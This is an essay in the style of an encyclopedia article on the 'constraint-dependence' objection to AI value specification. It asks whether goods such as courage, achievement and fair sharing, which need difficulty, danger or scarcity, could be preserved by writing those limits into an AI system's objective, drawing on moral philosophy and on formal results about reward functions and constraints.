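# Can goods that need limits be kept by writing the limits into an AI's objective?

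## The argument that some goods need limits, and the reply

The constraint-dependence argument is an objection to building a powerful AI system by giving it a statement of what people value and having it bring about as much of that as it can. According to the argument, achievement, courage, generosity and some other goods exist only where people face limits, so a system strong enough to remove the limits would destroy those goods too. A limit here is anything that stops people from getting what they want immediately and without effort or sacrifice, such as difficulty, scarcity, danger or death. The specification reply is that designers can write the limits into the system's goals along with everything else people value. Both belong to the debate over AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, but much of the material comes from moral philosophy, some of it more than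 two thousand years old.

A simple case shows most of what the two sides disagree about. A climber is about to attempt a hard, exposed route in a world where an AI system could lift anyone to any summit in a minute, or catch anyone who falls. Nobody needs anything from the summit, but the climber wants to stand there and to have climbed there. If the system lifts the climber, the climber gets the same view without having climbed. If it waits below and catches every fall, the climber can still make the climb, but it takes much less courage because the attempt cannot end badly. If it does neither, the climber may die in a fall that the system could easily have stopped.

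### What an objective is, and what happens to the things it leaves out

An objective is the function or ranking that designers build an AI system to score highly on. In the simplest version, it assigns a number to every possible state of the world, and the system acts to make that number as high as it can. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, trace this picture to rational choice theory, which represents a person's preferences as a single quantity defined over outcomes and treats choice as the attempt to maximize it. They think this picture describes human values poorly, but it dominates the field. Designers can also set an objective without writing it out. In one common method, people compare a system's answers, and developers then train the system to give answers that do well by those comparisons.

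Problems arise when an objective omits something a person cares about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) begins with King Midas, who starved after wishing that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then models the general case. A person cares about several attributes of the world and prefers more of each, but a robot's objective includes only some of them. Resources are finite, so increasing one attribute eventually means reducing another. The first theorem is that if the robot's efforts settle on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its lowest possible value there. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

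Their example is a system that recommends online content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of these four quantities cannot add up to more than 100. If the designer put all four in the objective, the system would produce 5 of each, a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and no quantity can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7 of each and none of the other two, a total of about 14. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss is unbounded, provided that the neglected attribute can fall far enough.

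How much damage a faulty objective does depends on how strongly the system optimizes for it. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, define an optimizer as a rule that takes a starting probability distribution over states of the world, an objective and a level of power *k*, and returns a new distribution. At *k* = 0 the distribution doesn't change. As *k* grows, probability concentrates on the states that score highest. One such rule multiplies the starting probability of each state *x* by e^(*k*·*g*(*x*)), where *g*(*x*) is the state's score, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Their example is a railway junction with four possible settings, one of which makes two trains collide. People rate the collision 0 and the other settings 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The system's objective matches these ratings except that it rates the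 collision 1. If all four settings start out equally likely, the formula gives the collision a probability of 25 percent at *k* = 0, about 70 percent at *k* = 10 and over 99 percent at *k* = 50, even though the error in the objective stays the same.

These arguments don't prove that every small error ends in disaster. In the simplest model that Cross and colleagues study, where people regard no state as perfect, some catastrophic objective can pass any test that lets through even one wrongly rated state. The result doesn't show how often this would happen. Carlsmith, in an essay from the series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, explains that two similar objectives agree on familiar cases, but extreme optimization searches far beyond those cases, where the objectives may disagree. Carlsmith adds that the argument is not airtight until somebody says when and why they would disagree.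 Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that, under realistic conditions, training always leaves a gap between a system's objective and what it actually pursues. Those debating limits mostly set this gap aside and ask what would happen if the system did pursue its objective.

### The argument

Applied to limits, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Some goods exist only where people face limits.
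2. These goods are worth having for their own sake, and a world without them is much poorer.
3. A strong optimizer changes the world in whatever way raises its score, and few limits lie beyond its power.
4. An objective that states human values gives a higher score to a world with fewer limits, because people want relief from difficulty, danger, shortage and death.
5. So a strong optimizer with such an objective removes the limits, and destroys the goods that need them.
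6. So designers should not give a strong optimizer such an objective.

Limits are more vulnerable than the neglected attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. In that model, the robot runs an attribute down because the attribute competes for resources. A limit is at risk even if it competes for nothing. By definition, it keeps people from what they want, so an objective that counts only what people get will count every limit as a loss. A system that scores points for summits reached and lives saved has a direct reason to lift the climber to the summit.

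The argument also differs from more general doubts about putting values into a formula. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues against all such formulas on three grounds: facts about what people choose do not settle what they ought to choose, human values have no common measure, and advanced AI systems change the world in which words like "consent" got their meaning. Someone could reject all three and still think an optimizer would ruin climbing.

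The claim that some goods depend on limits (premise 1) has a long history. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that the gods cannot be practicing justice, since they would look absurd making contracts and returning deposits. Courage hardly suits them either, since it means confronting dangers and running risks. He asks of generosity, "To whom will they give?" Praising them for temperance would be tasteless, since they have no bad appetites. Just before this passage, Aristotle makes the same point about human beings, saying that the generous need money to be generous with, the brave need power, and the temperate need opportunity.

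Aristotle's conclusion is awkward for anyone who wants to use the passage against AI. He thinks the gods still have contemplation, which he considers the best activity there is, and he ranks the life of practical virtue second to it, so he does not pity them. He also does not think people should look for occasions to be brave, and he calls anyone who would make enemies of his friends in order to have battles to fight "absolutely murderous".

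In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume applies a similar thought to a whole society. He argues that if nature gave everyone, without any work, more than the greediest appetite could want, nobody would divide things up, because there is no point in calling an object mine when I can replace it by stretching out my hand. People already treat air this way. In such a society, justice would be an "idle ceremonial". The rules of property also lapse in a shipwreck or a famine, when keeping to them would not save people. He concludes that justice has a place only between these extremes, where goods are short but work and fair dealing can provide enough for everyone.

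Hume and Aristotle disagree about generosity. Hume expects every social virtue except justice to flourish under abundance and "receive tenfold encrease", while Aristotle thinks there would be nobody to give to. They may have different things in mind. Goodwill among friends can survive plenty and perhaps grow with it, but nobody can give people what they lack when they lack nothing. The constraint-dependence argument relies on this narrower good, help that somebody needs. Both philosophers support premise 1, but the argument also needs premise 2, that the loss would be grave, and neither supports that. Hume traces the whole merit of justice to its usefulness, so on his account a society too rich to need justice has lost nothing worth regretting.

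Two more recent philosophers, Bernard Williams and Samuel Scheffler, come closer to supplying it by considering the limit that death sets. Williams argued in 1973 that an endless life would eventually become unbearably boring, because the desires that give a person reasons to go on living would run out. Scheffler's *Fear, Death, and Confidence* expresses qualified sympathy for Williams's view that death gives life its meaning. It accepts that people are reasonable to fear death, but concludes that they need to die if they are to keep their confidence in the value of what they do. In passages that Ferrero quotes at length in *Agency, Scarcity, and Mortality* (2015), Scheffler calls time "the ultimate scarce resource" and argues that its shortness forces people to decide what is worth doing. He thinks it is unclear how far ideas of value would guide anyone without that pressure. The Templeton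 Foundation's *The Legacy Paradox* compares this argument to John Rawls's account of how moderate scarcity of goods gives rise to justice, with moderate scarcity of time giving rise to value in the same way.

Ferrero accepts that setting priorities requires scarcity but denies that the scarcity has to come from death. Every choice permanently rules out some of what the alternatives offered, however long a person lives. Pain, disappointment and betrayal would also still hurt people who never died. If this is right, an AI system could abolish death and leave people with real priorities, as long as choosing one thing still ruled out another. For example, a route can have only one first ascent, even if the climber lives forever. But a system able to abolish death could probably also restore many of the lost alternatives, and then the scarcity that Ferrero relies on would itself need protecting.

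### Which goods need which limits

The goods in dispute depend on different limits, and the mountain has room for all of them.

| Limit | Goods that need it | On the mountain |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Achievement | A climber whom the system lifts has not climbed anything |
| Danger | Courage | A climber whom the system will catch has little to fear |
| Other people's need | Generosity, being needed | A stranded partner no longer needs the climber's rope |
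| Shortage | Fair sharing | With a bed in the hut for everyone, nobody has to take turns |
| Finite time | Priorities | With endless seasons, the climber can put off choosing between routes |

Keeping these limits can burden people other than those who gain from them. Difficulty mostly burdens the climber who has chosen the route, but danger can also burden the climber's family. Generosity requires somebody else to go without, so a system that preserved the good of giving would have to leave some people in need for the sake of the givers, which is much harder to defend than leaving a climb difficult.

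Most of these limits also support the goods that need them only in moderation, as Hume saw in the case of shortage. A route that no human could climb allows no more achievement than a staircase. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model differs here too, because it assumes that a person always prefers more of every attribute. If designers added danger to an objective as a quantity to increase, they would get a system that kills climbers, so they would have to specify how much danger, of what kind, and for whom.

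### The specification reply

Defenders of the reply accept the first three premises but dispute the fourth, that an objective stating human values will favor a world with fewer limits. They can say that an objective favoring such a world states human values badly, just as Midas's wish badly stated what he wanted. If achievement matters and needs difficulty, then an objective that omits difficulty is incomplete and should be revised to include it.

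This answer draws partly on Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also made the danger of incomplete objectives famous. He argued in 2009 that value is fragile, and that leaving out a single element, such as people's dislike of endless repetition, may make a future optimized for the rest worthless. His *31 Laws of Fun*, from the same year, proposed design rules for a future that people would enjoy living in, including rules about challenge and temptation. The essay *fun theory*, named after this line of thought, counts challenge among the many things a fulfilled life requires, along with love, learning and pleasure. On this view, difficulty is one ingredient of a good life among others, and whoever lists the ingredients should include it.

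Critics who explain that courage needs danger have already put the condition into words, so designers may be able to write the same condition into an objective. Strong optimization would then help preserve the limit, because a system that scores well only while a climbing route stays hard would keep it hard as effectively as it would otherwise have made it easy. Designers could also choose better limits than those found in nature, which fall on people more or less at random and are often much harsher than is useful. A famine leaves as little room for fair sharing as a glut does. An avalanche kills climbers asleep in their tents as readily as those on the wall, so an objective might keep the steep rock but prevent avalanches.

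The limits could enter the objective in at least four forms. The first is self-imposed rules, where people set limits on themselves and the objective requires the system to respect them. The climber announces that there will be no lift and no catching, and the system complies. Climbers already do something similar when they refuse bottled oxygen on high peaks. But the lift would still be available, and Yudkowsky warns that having a way around a challenge makes it feel less real "even if the cheat is diligently refused".

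Artificial scarcity is a shortage that the system maintains on purpose when it could supply more. The system might build a hut with only ten beds, so that climbers have to work out who sleeps inside. This form suits fair sharing and, if opportunities are scarce, setting priorities.

Games and simulations can give people a separate place where the limits hold, such as an artificial cliff or a simulated one with simulated falls, while life outside stays easy and safe. Bernard Suits, in his philosophy of games, and Nick Bostrom, in *Deep Utopia*, both take seriously the idea that people with no problems left might live this way. Aristotle would have objected to such a life, because he thought it "silly and utterly childish" to exert oneself for the sake of amusement, which he saw as a rest people take in order to get back to serious activity.

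In the last form, the system withholds help. It could lift the climber or catch the fall, but a rule in its objective keeps it from doing so. Nobody has to pretend, and the climber needs no willpower to refuse help because the system never offers it. This form can also protect generosity, since the system may leave a stranded partner for the climber to rescue. But a climber who depends on the system's restraint may call for help and not get it, whereas one who set their own rule can drop it halfway up the wall.

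Each of these forms replaces an unavoidable limit, which nobody chose and nobody can lift, with a chosen limit, which people or a system acting for them imposed or left in place though they could remove it. That gives the critic two ways to rebuild the argument. The critic can say that no objective captures the kind of limit that matters. The climber's courage depends on what would have happened after a slip, and a successful climb has no slip, so a score based on the final state of the world may miss that courage, though a score based on the whole course of events might do better. Even when an objective includes a limit, it may define it too crudely. For example, a system told to preserve difficulty, measured by hours on the wall, might just make the climb tedious. Cross and colleagues report an objection by Neth (2026) that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only objectives with something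 missing, then show that an objective sensitive to everything people care about can still be catastrophic.

Alternatively, the critic can grant that designers could state the limit perfectly and say that premise 1 was always about unavoidable limits. If a cliff is dangerous only because a system that could catch falling climbers is designed not to, it may be as deadly as before, but a climber may still feel that something has changed. So there are two questions: can an objective state such a limit, and is a limit imposed on purpose worth as much as an unavoidable one?

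## Formal theory: whether an objective can state a limit

In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined a future in which machines do all the work and people play computer games. Games take effort too, so somebody writes programs that play the hard parts, and eventually the player just stares at a screen that reads "YOU WIN". He thinks people end up there by judging every goal only by its result. Some goals should be judged that way. A researcher who has spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer should still buy one from an alien for thirty dollars, because one patient's suffering outweighs the pleasure of the search. But a cure can't give people a purpose forever, because the search ends once they have it. For a lasting purpose, he recommends valuing activities that extend through time ("4D states") rather than the condition of the world at one moment ("3D states").

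In his example, a race, the other runners have to be real, each runner has to use their own strength, and there has to be a real chance of losing. For that chance to be real, no outside optimizer can have already chosen the winner, though physics may still determine the result. Ruling out such an optimizer is the hardest of these conditions to write into an objective.

The state of the world at one moment may not show how it came about, even though people have memories and their boots show wear. A powerful system could carry someone to a summit, scuff their boots and give them memories of climbing. The final state would match that of a real climb, although nobody had climbed. Yudkowsky holds that people can reasonably care about this difference even if they never discover it, just as they can care whether the one they love is a person or a convincing chatbot.

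So it matters what an objective scores. It can score an outcome (the final state of the world), a history (the whole course of events leading to it) or a policy (the rule for how the system would act in every situation, including ones that never arise).

### Why a score for histories exists, and how little that proves

If there are finitely many histories and a person can rank them from worst to best, the ranking is easy to turn into a score. The worst history gets 1, the next gets 2, and so on, with tied histories getting the same number. This works for any ranking, including one that puts a hard climb above an easy ride to the same summit.

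An AI system rarely knows which history its actions will produce, so it also needs to compare gambles. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, apply to histories a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns people whose preferences meet four conditions:

- They can compare any two gambles, even if only to call them equally good (completeness).
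- Their preferences never run in a circle (transitivity).
- If they prefer climbing to riding, they also prefer a coin toss between climbing and staying home to a coin toss between riding and staying home (independence).
- If they rank climbing above riding and riding above dying, then some gamble between climbing and dying is exactly as good to them as riding (continuity).

For anyone who meets all four, a utility function can give each history a number so that they always prefer the gamble with the higher average number. Suppose a fatal fall gets 0 and an unaided climb gets 100. If a climber is indifferent between a certain lift to the summit and a gamble with a 99 percent chance of climbing it unaided and a 1 percent chance of a fatal fall, the lift gets 99. The lift's number is that high mostly because dying is so bad. The numbers are not absolute, since doubling them all or adding five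 to each leaves every preference unchanged.

The theorem answers the objection that valuing a process is incompatible with having a utility function. It is much less useful to a designer, because it only assigns numbers to a complete ranking that the designer must already have. It can't help anyone decide how much danger a climb should have, and it applies equally to a ranking that puts fatal falls at the top. The ranking may also be far too long to write out, since a day with thirty yes-or-no events has more than a billion possible histories. Bowling and colleagues show that a utility function over histories always yields a running score, in which each step earns whatever it adds to the value of the history so far. But they note that computing this score can require complete memory of the past, which may be more than any real system has.

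### Scoring one step at a time

Reinforcement learning trains systems by trial and error. A reward function normally gives each step a number based only on the current situation, the action and sometimes the immediate result. The system tries to maximize the expected total of these rewards, usually giving later ones less weight. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward function of this kind.

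In one of their examples, a system passes through two situations and chooses between two actions in each. The acceptable policies are the two that choose differently in the two situations. Taking turns has this form. Suppose that a mountain hut has one free bed, that Ana and Ben stay for two nights, and that the system assigns the bed. It should give each of them one night, in either order. Let the reward for giving Ana the bed be *a*₁ on the first night and *a*₂ on the second, and let the rewards for Ben be *b*₁ and *b*₂. The four possible totals are:

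- Ana, then Ben: *a*₁ + *b*₂
- Ben, then Ana: *b*₁ + *a*₂
- Ana both nights: *a*₁ + *a*₂
- Ben both nights: *b*₁ + *b*₂

Together, the two fair schedules score the same as the two unfair ones. So if each fair schedule scores 10, the unfair ones score 20 between them, and at least one scores 10 or more. No choice of rewards puts both fair schedules above both unfair ones, because the reward for the second night can't depend on who had the bed on the first.

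Bowling and colleagues prove that a one-step reward can represent a person's preferences exactly when the preferences meet the four conditions above and a fifth, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Under the fifth condition, putting the same event before each of two histories may shrink the difference in value between them by some factor, or erase it, but may not reverse it. Fairness violates this condition because it does reverse the difference. After Ana has had the bed, it is better for Ben to have it next, and after Ben has had it, it is better for Ana to have it next.

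There are two easy ways around this obstacle. If the description of the second night records who slept in the bed on the first, a one-step reward can favor the person who missed out. Designers can also keep separate scores for Ana's nights and Ben's, and require each to reach at least 1. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) studies the second method and finds that several one-step rewards together can pick out sets of acceptable policies that no single reward can.

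The obstacle isn't confined to odd cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, most with four situations and three actions, and tested 200 sets at each setting. At nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward function, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. But they also give an efficient procedure that, for a known environment, either finds a suitable reward function or establishes that none exists. The difficulty with goods like fair sharing is therefore keeping track of the relevant information, which gives the critic no general reason to think that an objective can't include them.

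### What could happen

Danger raises a different problem, because a route can be dangerous even when nothing goes wrong. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) discusses "modal tasks", which depend on what is possible as well as on what occurs. Its example is the instruction that a robot should always be able to return to its starting point. A robot can obey this instruction without ever going back. It would violate the instruction if it rolled down a step it couldn't climb back up, even if nothing visibly went wrong.

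To formalize such tasks, they use a modal reward function, which can depend on the rules that determine which situations can follow from which. For example, a robot might earn 1 point for reaching its goal and lose 1 point for entering any place from which it can't return. They prove that in any one environment whose rules are known, some ordinary reward function ranks all policies in the same way as the modal one. But unless the modal part makes no real difference, no single ordinary reward function does so in every environment. A designer who knows the building can penalize each place the robot can't return from, but would need a new list of places for a building with a different layout.

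The same would apply to a designer who listed the dangerous ledges on one cliff. A modal reward needs no such list, because it can refer directly to whether a fall from a given ledge would be deadly. Skalse and Abate add that modal rewards may also be more robust to errors, because a system trained in an imperfect simulation is safer if it also avoids places close to disaster.

However, their definition covers what the environment makes possible, and the climber's problem depends partly on what the system would do. Suppose the system is secretly ready to catch every fall. Because it could also stand by, the environment's rules still allow a deadly fall. A modal reward of this kind therefore counts the cliff as dangerous, although nobody will ever die there. To classify the cliff correctly, the objective has to treat the system's own choices as part of what makes it dangerous or safe.

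### Four policies for one climb

Suppose the system is choosing among four policies: carry the climber up, secretly guard the climb, offer rescue by radio, or leave the climber alone. The table shows a day when the climber reaches the summit without slipping, with invented scores out of 11.

| Policy | What people can observe | What the system would do after a slip | Outcome score | History score | Policy score |
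|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlift | The system carries the climber up | Nobody is climbing, so nobody can slip | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Secret guard | The climber goes up expecting no help | Catch the climber | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Rescue on request | The climber goes up with a radio and never uses it | Rescue the climber if they call | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| No rescue | The climber goes up expecting no help | Nothing | 10 | 10 | 11 |

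An outcome score that depends only on whether the climber is alive and on the summit must be the same for all four cases. A history score can be lower for the airlift, because nobody climbed. It can also differ for rescue on request, because the radio was in the climber's pack all day and an easy way out may diminish a climb even if nobody uses it. But it must be the same for the secretly guarded climb and the unguarded one, because people could observe no difference between them. Only a score that depends on the third column can distinguish those two.

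A more complete record might show a drone waiting behind the ridge, and an objective that scores histories could then penalize the drone's presence. But the drone matters only as evidence of what the system would have done, and a system fast enough to catch anyone might leave no such evidence.

This comparison concerns a single successful day. Over many climbs the two policies produce different histories, because some climbers slip. If one climb in a hundred involves a slip that would be fatal without help, 300 unguarded climbs have only about a 5 percent chance of passing without a death, so people who saw such a run would begin to suspect that the climbs were guarded. A system that compares expected scores also accounts for the slips, so scoring histories might seem to be enough.

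If a successful climb scores 10 points, a slip that ends in a catch scores 6, and a fatal fall scores −90, and climbers slip in 1 percent of climbs, then guarding averages 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 6 = 9.96 points. Leaving the climber alone averages 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 90 = 9.00, so the system guards. Successful climbs add the same amount to both averages, so the designers can change the result only by changing the scores for slips, and the system will leave the climber alone only if a fatal fall scores higher than a catch. They could arrange this by subtracting 97 points for every catch, much as designers of some tutoring systems penalize giving the student the answer, which would make a catch score −91, one point lower than a fatal fall.

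Hardly anyone who values courage believes that. They value a successful climb that could have gone badly, and an objective can reward this if it scores policies. Suppose that a successful climb earns one extra point whenever the system would not have caught the climber in a fall. The unguarded policy is now worth 0.99 × 11 − 0.01 × 90 = 9.99, slightly more than the 9.96 for guarding, and a death still scores far worse than a catch.

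The bonus works only for a system that chooses its whole policy in advance and keeps to it, even when that means letting a climber die. Once a climber has slipped, that climb can no longer earn the bonus, and a catch is worth 96 points more than a death, so a system that reconsiders at that moment will catch the climber. But a system that would catch a falling climber does not qualify for the bonus on its successful climbs either. A penalty for each catch avoids this problem because it changes what the system prefers at the moment of the slip.

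Formal work supports the distinction between scoring histories and scoring policies. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of stating an objective, checking for every pair whether one can express every ranking of policies that the other can. They found that a function that assigns numbers directly to policies can separate two policies that differ only in situations that never arise, while methods that judge a policy by the histories it produces can't, even if they combine many rewards in any way the designer likes. Abel and colleagues had already given a small example, in which the acceptable policy and an unacceptable one differ only in a place that the system never reaches.

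Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption. They assume that people compare policies only by the histories the policies make likely, so their theory doesn't cover anyone who prefers one of two policies with identical histories. This may matter little for danger, since a climber who has no chance of slipping isn't in danger with or without a guard. It matters more for independence. Suppose a climber was certain to choose the south face, but the system would have turned the climber back for choosing the north. The histories are the same as under a system that left the choice open, but many people would say the climber was free to choose only under the system that left it open.

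An objective can be stated and still be unusable. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive methods they studied, including arbitrary functions of policies, are too hard to optimize in general. But a designer doesn't need an arbitrary function. The bonus in the climbing example depends only on whether the system's policy would lead it to catch a falling climber.

### A small gift that decides the result

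Yudkowsky gives an example in which the amount of help is tiny and the loss of control is complete. An AI's aim is for a person to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that the person, left alone, will earn $999,750, so it hands over $250 and leaves. By one count, the person did 99.975 percent of the work. But if the AI had predicted that they would do nothing, it would have handed over the whole million, so they were going to end up with $1,000,000 whatever they did.

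Yudkowsky compares this AI with one that gives a flat $1,000,000 regardless of what the person will earn. A third AI in the comparison gives a flat $250.

| The AI's policy | If the person works | If the person does nothing | Difference the work makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make up any shortfall below $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Give $250 regardless | $1,000,000 | $250 | $999,750 |
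| Give $1,000,000 regardless | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |

When the person works, the first two policies produce the same history of a $250 gift, a great deal of effort and a final total of $1,000,000, but the effort made almost all the difference under the second policy and none under the first. The third AI gives 4,000 times as much as the second and takes away no more of the person's control. An objective that simply penalized the amount of help would therefore wrongly rank making up the shortfall above giving the flat million, although of the two only the flat million leaves the result under the person's control.

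The last column of the table is a counterfactual condition in a form that a designer could use. It measures how much the result would have changed if the person had acted differently. But the designer has to specify what stays fixed in the comparison. Once the AI has handed over $250 and gone, a person who stops working will end up with $250. So if the comparison holds the gift fixed, the work made a difference of $999,750 even under the first policy. If it holds the AI's policy fixed, the gift changes along with the prediction and the work made no difference. Yudkowsky's argument depends on holding the policy fixed. An objective that held the gift fixed would allow the arrangement he objects to.

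He also considers an AI that gives the person $1,000,000 because it has calculated that this will bring them to exactly $1,999,750, its target total. The gift is the same as the flat gift in the table, but the AI would have changed it if it had predicted a different total. He accepts that he would object to this too, and that his preference therefore depends on how the AI reached its decision. This makes the preference hard to satisfy, but he doesn't think it is unreasonable.

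His own suggestion is to help people through stable general rules instead of adjusting the help to each person. People don't expect exceptions to gravity, because they understand how it works, and they build airplanes accordingly. A system might similarly improve the rules of the world and then let people decide how to use them. On the mountain, it could put deep snow under every cliff below a certain height and do nothing about higher ones. Climbers would know the rule and could choose their risks. This makes the counterfactual condition much easier to check, because a public rule already determines what the system would do in each case. But part of the problem remains, because a system that could predict every climb would know, when it chose the height, which climbers would die under each possible rule. Designers would also have to restrict how the system picks the rule, to keep the rule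 from becoming another way of choosing results.

### Weighted terms and hard constraints

Even a well-defined limit has to fit into an objective alongside comfort, safety and everything else people want. The simplest method is to add it as one more weighted term. Suppose the system sets the danger of a route at a level *x* between 0 and 10. Each point of danger it removes adds 1 to the score for safety, and each point it leaves adds *w* to the score for courage, so the total is (10 − *x*) + *w* × *x*. This total is highest at no danger when *w* is below 1 and at maximum danger when *w* is above 1. At *w* = 1, every level scores the same, so a designer who wants a danger level of 3 can't get it reliably with any weight.

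Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same point with a problem from trigonometry: minimize cos *x*, for *x* between 0° and 90°, while keeping sin *x* at or below a set level. If the level is 0.5, the answer is 30°. If the designers instead minimize cos *x* plus a weight times sin *x*, no weight gives 30°. Every weight below 1 gives 90°, where the sine is twice the permitted level, and every weight above 1 gives 0°, where the sine is zero and the cosine is at its largest.

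Weights do better when each additional point of danger adds less value than the one before. Suppose courage is worth 3.46 times the square root of the danger level, *x*. The best level is then about 3, as the designer wanted. But if more people start to depend on each climber, so that each point of danger reduces safety by 2 points instead of 1, the best level drops to about 0.75, even though the part of the objective that deals with courage hasn't changed. A weight sets a rate of exchange between goods, so the system abandons the limit when it can gain more from other goods by doing so.

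A hard constraint states the level itself. If the designers require a danger level of at least 3, the system will choose exactly 3 however many people die at that level, because more danger would reduce safety without improving anything else in the objective. Ramirez and colleagues recommend constraints for requirements that are not negotiable, partly because anyone can check a stated level and see when somebody has relaxed it. They don't recommend them for ordinary preferences that people are willing to trade against other things. Courage on a mountain may well be such a preference. If the number of deaths doubled, most people would want the route made safer, and the constraint would prevent that.

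Hard constraints can also conflict with the theory that guaranteed a score. Skalse and Abate prove that a single one-step reward can combine several goals only by adding them up with fixed weights. Apart from trivial cases, it can't express "reach this level of one thing, then maximize another". Bowling and colleagues show that constraints on averages can also violate the independence condition. Suppose the system may give climbers at most 2 hours of help a day on average. Plan A is worth 5 points and uses 1 hour, plan B is worth 9 points and uses 3 hours, and plan C is worth nothing and uses no help. The system has to prefer A to B, because B exceeds the limit. Now suppose it must choose between two coin tosses, one between A and C and the other between B and C. The first is worth 2.5 points and uses half an hour on average, and the second is worth 4.5 points and uses an hour and a half.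 Both are within the limit, so the system now prefers the toss that includes B, a reversal that no utility function can produce.

Designers could avoid the reversal by forbidding more than 2 hours of help on any day, so that even a small chance of plan B is unacceptable, but that breaks the continuity condition instead. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study such rankings, in which any chance of a certain outcome, however small, is worse than none. They show that these rankings need two numbers in order of priority. The system first makes the forbidden outcome as unlikely as it can, and uses the second number only to choose among policies that tie on the first. They intend the method for safety, but applied to climbing, it would require the system to prevent every climb that carries any risk if the forbidden outcome is a death, or to rule out rescues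 no matter how many lives they would save if the forbidden outcome is a rescue.

Designers can still use constraints, but they need a richer language than a single reward. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) review such languages and list constraints and strict priorities among those that can express more than one-step rewards. They also propose that a reward function gets its meaning from the preferences it represents, which in standard cases are a ranking of policies. On this view, two functions that look different have the same meaning if they rank every policy alike, and a designer should decide which policies preserve the limit before looking for a formula.

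The choice of constraint matters because a system that only just meets a constraint will do so in whatever way least reduces the rest of its objective. Suppose designers try to keep climbing dangerous by requiring that at least one climb in a hundred end in death. In a season of good weather and careful climbers, the system would have to push people off the wall to reach the quota. A rule that forbids the system to catch anyone gives it no reason to push, but the system could obey that rule and still remove the danger by strengthening the handholds overnight or sending weaker climbers to easier routes.

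To close that gap, designers could require that each climber's chance of a fatal fall be the same under the system's policy as it would be if the system left the mountain alone. This requirement covers every way the system might interfere, and it never rewards a death. An objective can state this limit, but only by referring to everything the optimizer would do.

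## Value theory: what difficulty and scarcity are worth when nobody needs them

Even if designers can state a limit exactly, they need a reason to keep it. Most difficult work produces something people need, such as a harvest or a cure, so it is hard to tell how much of its worth comes from the difficulty and how much from the food or health. Games separate the two because players take on difficulties they could easily avoid, in pursuit of goals nobody needs. Philosophers who study the worth of chosen limits therefore often write about games such as golf.

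### What a game is

Bernard Suits's *The Grasshopper* (1978) is a philosophical dialogue about the insect in Aesop's fable who plays all summer while the ants work, and then starves. Suits takes the Grasshopper's side and has him defend his life by defining what it is to play a game. The definition, which appears in full in The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026), has four parts:

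- The goal is a state of affairs that people can describe, and bring about, without the game. In golf it is a ball in a hole, and in climbing it is standing on a summit. Suits calls this the prelusory goal, from the Latin word for a game.
- The means are only those that the rules permit.
- The rules forbid more efficient means in favor of less efficient ones. A golfer may not carry the ball to the hole, and a climber may not take a helicopter.
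- The attitude is that players accept the rules just because the rules make the activity possible.

Suits also has a shorter version, in which playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

A person's attitude toward an inefficient method separates a game from a hardship. *Games and the Good* contains an essay each by Thomas Hurka and Tasioulas on why games are worth playing, and Hurka's starts from Suits's definition of a game. He describes a farmer who harvests a field by hand because he can't afford a machine. The farmer isn't playing a game because he wishes he didn't have to work this way, whereas a climber who would turn down a helicopter is playing one.

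The rules also determine what counts as winning. Someone who cheats at cards may take the money, but Suits points out that the cheat is no longer trying to win the game, only to get money. An AI system that drops a golf ball into the hole has achieved the prelusory goal, but it hasn't won a round of golf or helped anyone else win one.

### Suits's Utopia and how it ends

Suits uses his definition to describe a life without scarcity. He argues that the goal of work is to make work unnecessary. Prudent people give up something good, such as leisure, only when they must to get something better, such as survival, and they try to reduce the number of these sacrifices to zero. In his Utopia no such sacrifices remain, and as Hurka (2019) describes it in *From golf to Grand Theft Auto, why do we love playing games?*, people can have a beautiful house, a complete scientific understanding of the universe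 or an ideal sexual partner by snapping their fingers.

Suits then asks what Utopians would do all day, and rejects one answer after another. Nobody has to work. Art loses its subject, according to a passage in Ploughshares' *Sports in Utopia*, because it is about hopes, frustrations and moral dilemmas, which Utopians don't have. Suits thinks love and friendship would disappear too. Any remaining activity has to take effort and be worth doing for its own sake, and he thinks only games qualify. They give people something to strive for, and abundance doesn't make the striving pointless, because nobody needs the goal.

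This argument by elimination is weak. Friends can enjoy each other's company without needing anything from each other, and Hume expected goodwill to grow under abundance. Hurka admires Suits's definition of games but rejects the claim that games are the supreme good. He argues only that they are one good among others, which is all the specification reply requires.

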